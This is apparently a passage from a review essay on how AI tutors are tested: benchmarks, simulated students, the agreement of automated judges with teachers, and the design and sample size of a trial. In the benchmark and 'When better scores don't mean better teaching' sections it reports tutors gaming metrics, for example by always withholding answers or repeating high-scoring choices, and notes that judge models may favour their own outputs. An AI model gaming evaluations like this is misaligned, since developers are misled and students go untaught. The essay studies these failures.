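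Yang and colleagues also measured how the simulated students responded to teaching. After an explanation, the mathematics students corrected 92% of their errors, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. This measure counts how often the simulated students reached the right answer, not how often they did what the real student did next. A high score may therefore mean that the simulated students are too easy to teach, since one that accurately reproduced a real student's stubborn misconception would score lower.

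They then used the pooled simulator, before adapting it to individuals, to train a chess tutor. Chess experts judged 91% of the tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 76% before reinforcement learning and 72% after training with GPT-5.4 as the student. The experts also rated its guidance and personalization higher. The tutor's reward included separate checks on teaching style and on whether the explanation described the board correctly. These checks, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked, may explain much of the improvement. The experts rated the explanations but did not test whether players learned from them.

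## How to test whether a tutor diagnoses and withholds well

Like the chess experts' ratings, most tests of AI tutors don't measure what students learn. Rating a message takes minutes, but finding out what a student remembers takes weeks. The table orders four kinds of test by how close they come to measuring learning. The example is a student who answers 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and then types "idk".

| Test | What a pass looks like | How a tutor could still fail the next test |
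|---|---|---|
| Rating of a single reply | The tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 | It asks a similar question after every "idk" and never explains |
| Whole conversation with a simulated student | The tutor changes its approach, and the simulated student gives up the false rule | A real student doesn't follow the comparison and guesses |
| The student's next attempt | A real student changes the answer to 5/6 | The student only followed the last hint |
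| Delayed unaided test | The student solves 2/3 + 1/4 two weeks later | Nothing follows, though the test covers only this skill |

A tutor's effect on a student's next attempt can be quite different from its effect later. Students with NUMI were 8 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right, but only about 3 points ahead on the matching question a week later.

Students' next attempts still show whether they act on what the tutor tells them, which ratings miss. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) used about 10,000 code submissions from programming students to measure whether each student's next edit followed the tutor's feedback and brought the program closer to working. Some students would have made the same edit anyway, so the measure can give a tutor too much credit.

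### Scoring one reply at a time

The best-known test of single replies was a 2025 competition at BEA, a workshop on language technology for education. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, describe how it worked. The organisers took mathematics conversations that ended with a student's mistake and collected possible replies from seven language models and from human tutors. They then labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four points:

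- whether it recognizes the mistake
- whether it shows where the mistake is
- whether it gives useful guidance without revealing the answer
- whether it makes clear what the student should do next

The competition tested automated judges of tutoring rather than tutors, with more than 50 teams building programs to predict these labels. The main score was macro F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight, however rare it is. A program that always answered "yes" on the first point would be right 74% of the time but score only 28 out of 100. The best programs scored 72 for recognizing the mistake, 60 for locating it and 58 for guidance. They were therefore weakest on the category that includes withholding the answer, one of the two decisions that matter most here. The best programs scored 97 at identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply, which suggests that a judge could easily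 learn to reward a familiar style.

*MathTutorBench* (2025) tests AI tutors on tasks that include solving problems, asking guiding questions, and finding and correcting students' mistakes. A model that solves problems well does not necessarily do well on the other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 for solving problems but 0.37 for locating mistakes, while a very small Llama model scored 0.60 for solving problems and 0.41 for locating mistakes. For open-ended replies, the benchmark uses a scoring model trained to rate guidance above giving away the answer. A tutor can therefore score well on these replies by always withholding the answer, even from a student who has never seen the method.

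Scale Labs' *TutorBench* has 1,490 examples from science, mathematics and computing, with 15,220 pass-or-fail criteria written by expert tutors. A response gains five points for very desirable behaviour and loses five for giving away the answer when the task calls for a hint. Muse Spark leads the current rankings with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, is still third with 55.7%, but the rankings do not include the newest models. Scale Labs kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so these scores don't mean that models fail half the time in ordinary tutoring.

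*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) used this kind of test to compare replies to the same student mistakes. It found that the stronger models scored close to expert tutors, while novice tutors scored clearly lower.

However, these tests all show the tutor a mistake, some working or a question. *Mind the Knowledge Gap* (Li, Morley and Zaki, 2025) addresses an earlier step. It proposes a two-level interactive test of whether a model can detect a student's misconceptions and gaps in prior knowledge. Its contribution is the test rather than a ranking of models.

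### Testing when to help and when to hold back

The closest 2026 successor to these benchmarks is TutorMoments, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks tend to reward the same behaviour in every situation, such as never giving the answer. They asked experienced teachers to read transcripts of real mathematics tutoring and mark moments when the student needed support or was ready for a harder challenge. At each of these moments, a language model took over from the human tutor and wrote three messages to a simulated student.

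The researchers tried each model with a plain prompt, which told it to use what it knew about great tutoring, and a detailed prompt, which explained when to support and when to challenge. For four of the seven models, the table gives the share of moments each handled appropriately. A model got no credit if it helped too much.

| Tutor | Supported a student who needed it: plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Challenged a student who was ready: plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
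|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 86% | 21% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 90% | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 71% | 9% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 77% | 5% | 53% |

The original human tutors scored 46% for support and 18% for challenge. The teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so these scores don't show that the models were better.

A tutor could also get high scores without adapting. The scoring allows support and challenge in the same moment, so a model that always gives a hint and then asks for a justification could pass both tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each model's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was almost the same with both prompts, even though its challenge score quadrupled. It may have just asked all students to justify their answers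 more often, which is little help to a student who can only write "idk".

Two other new benchmarks cover students whom earlier ones left out. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) uses case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties. The best of 11 models met a given criterion in only 55.8% of cases when it had to write its own reply. Models did better when they chose a suitable strategy from a list. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) had five tutors teach simulated students who were engaged, gaming the system, wheel-spinning, off task or a mixture. The tutors' ranking stayed the same, but their scores changed with the type of student. A school therefore could not learn from the ranking alone how well the top tutor handles a student who is stuck.

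Conversations with simulated students are only as informative as the students are realistic, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that hardly anyone checks this thoroughly. In Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), the simulated student could read a transcript of what the real student went on to say, but it still tended to learn unnaturally well. *TutorMoments* therefore warns that its scores measure how the tutor behaves, not whether a student learned.

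### How well automated judges agree with teachers

Teachers often disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. When several teachers in TutorMoments commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for challenge.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked experienced tutors to rate replies to students' mistakes for usefulness, care and sounding human. The reliability of the ratings was 0.81 for one set of conversations and 0.77 for another, where 1 is perfect. But those figures describe the average of six tutors. A standard formula converts them to the reliability of one tutor:

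reliability of one rater = R ÷ (6 − 5R)

This gives about 0.42 (0.81 ÷ 1.95) when R = 0.81, and about 0.36 when R = 0.77. One teacher's opinion of a reply is therefore a weak standard for testing a judge, and a developer should average the opinions of several teachers.

Automated judges do best with narrow criteria. On TutorBench, agreement between the judge (Claude Sonnet 4) and people was slightly higher than agreement among people, 0.78 against 0.75. TutorBench's criteria are specific to each example, so grading does not require a general definition of good teaching.

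The judge in TutorMoments had to interpret each tutor's strategy, and its accuracy varied by strategy. Compared with teachers' descriptions, its F1 score was 0.93 for support, 0.70 for too much help and 0.64 for challenge. It missed about 45% of the challenges teachers described, so the scores for challenge are less certain than those for support. The judge was also Claude Opus 4.8, one of the tutors under test, and models may favour their own writing.

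Quiet students can also mislead a judge. In *ConvoLearn* (2026), an automated scorer gave the tutor higher marks with simulated students who had little interest and replied "ok", "I guess" or "idk" than with other students. The researchers think these short, passive replies led the tutor to write more focused messages, which the scorer rewarded. The higher marks don't necessarily mean that the tutor taught these students better.

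A tutor's measured success can depend more on the rule for counting successes than on the tutor. In their tests of misconceptions, Lee and colleagues found that the choice of rule affected measured success more than any change they made to the models.

### When better scores don't mean better teaching

A developer who trusts a score may train a tutor to raise it. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tested what happens when a developer does this. They asked a model to plan five learning activities for a student and make five choices about each, such as how much support to give. They scored each choice from −1 to 1 by how well it suited the student's knowledge and situation, and used the average as their metric.

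In one study, researchers trained a model on corrected versions of the plans that had scored worst. The average metric score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but ratings by 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans came from which model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The trained model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in all five activities. The educators noticed that the plan never progressed, but the metric could not detect this because it scored each choice as if the student had learned nothing from the previous activity.

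A score for withholding could have the same problem. If every guiding question earns a point, a tutor scores best by continuing to ask questions, which teachers had to stop LearnLM from doing on Eedi.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared ratings directly with learning, although they studied whole-class lessons rather than tutoring. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. They compared these ratings with experts' ratings and with an estimate of how much more each teacher's pupils had progressed over the year than expected from their earlier results.

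The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the experts' ratings. Models that were closer to the experts did not predict pupils' progress any better, and ratings were often higher for teachers whose pupils had progressed less. Combining several models made this worse. Even an excellent judge would predict a year's progress poorly from part of one lesson, but that explains a weak link between ratings and progress more easily than a negative one. A similar study of tutoring would rate conversations and check whether the students in the higher-rated ones remembered more.

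### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, an education research group. OpenAI argued that one exam after a short study session does not measure how students' habits change over months of using a chatbot.

The suite uses automated classifiers to find moments in real, de-identified chats when a student is learning something. Other programs grade whether the student achieved their aim and whether the chatbot taught well, and track each student's persistence and engagement over time. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking before, during and after the period in which they use the chatbot. Schools can add exam results if they have them. OpenAI and its partners are testing the suite with nearly 20,000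 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and OpenAI intends to make it public.

*OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on a Durham University site, objects that a company invites doubts about its motives and its measure when it invents a new one to show that its product works. The post notes that OpenAI's own trial of study mode had found gains in only one of two subjects.

The objection is reasonable, but the suite still has some value. OpenAI is right that a single exam is not enough, and the university partners and established tests provide some outside control. The automated grades are harder to trust because OpenAI has a commercial interest in what counts as good teaching or persistence. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by showing that those grades predict results on delayed, unaided exams that someone else sets and marks.

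### How much evidence reaches the strongest level

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* sorted 88 studies of language-model tutoring by the strongest claim each could support. The counts are cumulative, so a study that measured learning also appears in the rows above.

| Evidence reached | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching, as rated by people or models | 76 |
| Effect on a later task or on behaviour | 27 |
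| Learning by real students | 10 |
| Delayed retention or use on new kinds of problem | 1 |

Many of these papers were about simulators or automated judges and were not designed to measure learning. But even among the 34 studies that reported some later outcome, only one reached the last row.

The evidence looks more encouraging in a November 2026 review by the Stanford SCALE Initiative, which covered 52 papers that tested the effects of AI in education with randomised trials or similar methods, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies involved American school students using AI themselves, while the March review included no such studies. The reviewers still warn against applying the findings broadly to American schools.

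The two reviews use different measures of how strong a study is. A randomised trial can show that a tutor caused a difference, but that difference may be in a test taken five minutes later. Stanford's 52 papers also include studies of AI for teachers, so fewer than 52 tested a tutor with a delayed unaided test. The other review suggests that far fewer did.

### An illustrative test for students who can't explain

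None of these benchmarks focuses on students who can't say what confuses them. The design below illustrates how researchers could test a tutor with such students, but nobody has run it.

The first part of the test uses simulated students, each with a hidden cause of confusion and a fixed procedure for producing answers. Each student starts with either "idk" or an unexplained wrong answer to 1/2 + 1/3, then replies only with an answer, "ok", "idk" or a choice between options.

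| Hidden cause | Answer to 1/2 + 1/3 | Answer to 2/3 + 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slip by a student who knows the method | 2/5 | 11/12 (correct) |
| Adds the numerators and adds the denominators | 2/5 | 3/7 |
| Finds a common denominator but leaves the numerators unchanged | 2/6 | 3/12 |
| Multiplies the fractions | 1/6 | 2/12 |
| Adds the denominators for the top and multiplies them for the bottom | 5/6 (correct) | 7/12 |
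| Has no method | None | None |

The answer 2/5 has two possible causes, so the tutor has to set another problem or ask a question. The student in the fifth row always starts with "idk". If the tutor asks for an attempt, this student gets the first problem right by accident. After every reply, the tutor privately records the most likely cause or "can't tell yet".

| Score | How to count it | How to stop a tutor from gaming it |
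|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Share of students whose cause the tutor has identified after six messages | Compare with guessing, which is right one time in six if the causes are equally common |
| Turns needed | Messages before the tutor settles on the right cause | Count a wrong final diagnosis as the full six |
| Answer leakage | Share of students who could have found the next step but were told it | Also count students with no method who never got an explanation |
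| Delayed performance | Real students' results two weeks later, without the tutor | Use new problems on which each false rule gives a different wrong answer |

The last score comes from the second part of the test, which uses real students. Researchers would first give a written test and select students whose answers consistently fit one of the false rules. They would then randomly assign each student to the tutor or to a clear written explanation, and give both groups the same practice problems. In the tutor group, a student's first message could only be "idk" or an answer.

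### How many students the test needs

A useful trial should be able to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, since the gain in the second year of the Khanmigo trial was only about 0.08. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting one that is. These choices correspond to the values 1.960 and 0.842 on a bell curve:

students in each group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

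The trial therefore needs about 3,140 students in total. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many, and an effect of 0.08 SD would take about 2,450 students in each group. Using scores from an earlier test reduces the number needed, because they account for some of the differences between students. If those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final test, the trial would need about 800 students in each group to detect the original effect.

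Randomising whole classes raises the number, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores:

multiplier = 1 + (students per class − 1) × share of variation that lies between classes

If each class has 25 students and a tenth of the variation is between classes, the sample-size multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Without an earlier test to adjust for, each group would need about 5,340 students, or 214 classes.

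The illustrative test would enrol only students with an identified false rule. If five students in each class qualified, the multiplier would fall to 1.4 and each group would need about 2,200 students, but they would have to come from 440 classes. Randomising individual students would be much easier, as long as students with the tutor didn't share its help with classmates.

The simulated part needs far fewer resources. With 400 conversations, a diagnosis rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Researchers could run the simulation first, exclude any tutor that can't tell the false rules apart, and then test one that can with the 3,140 students.
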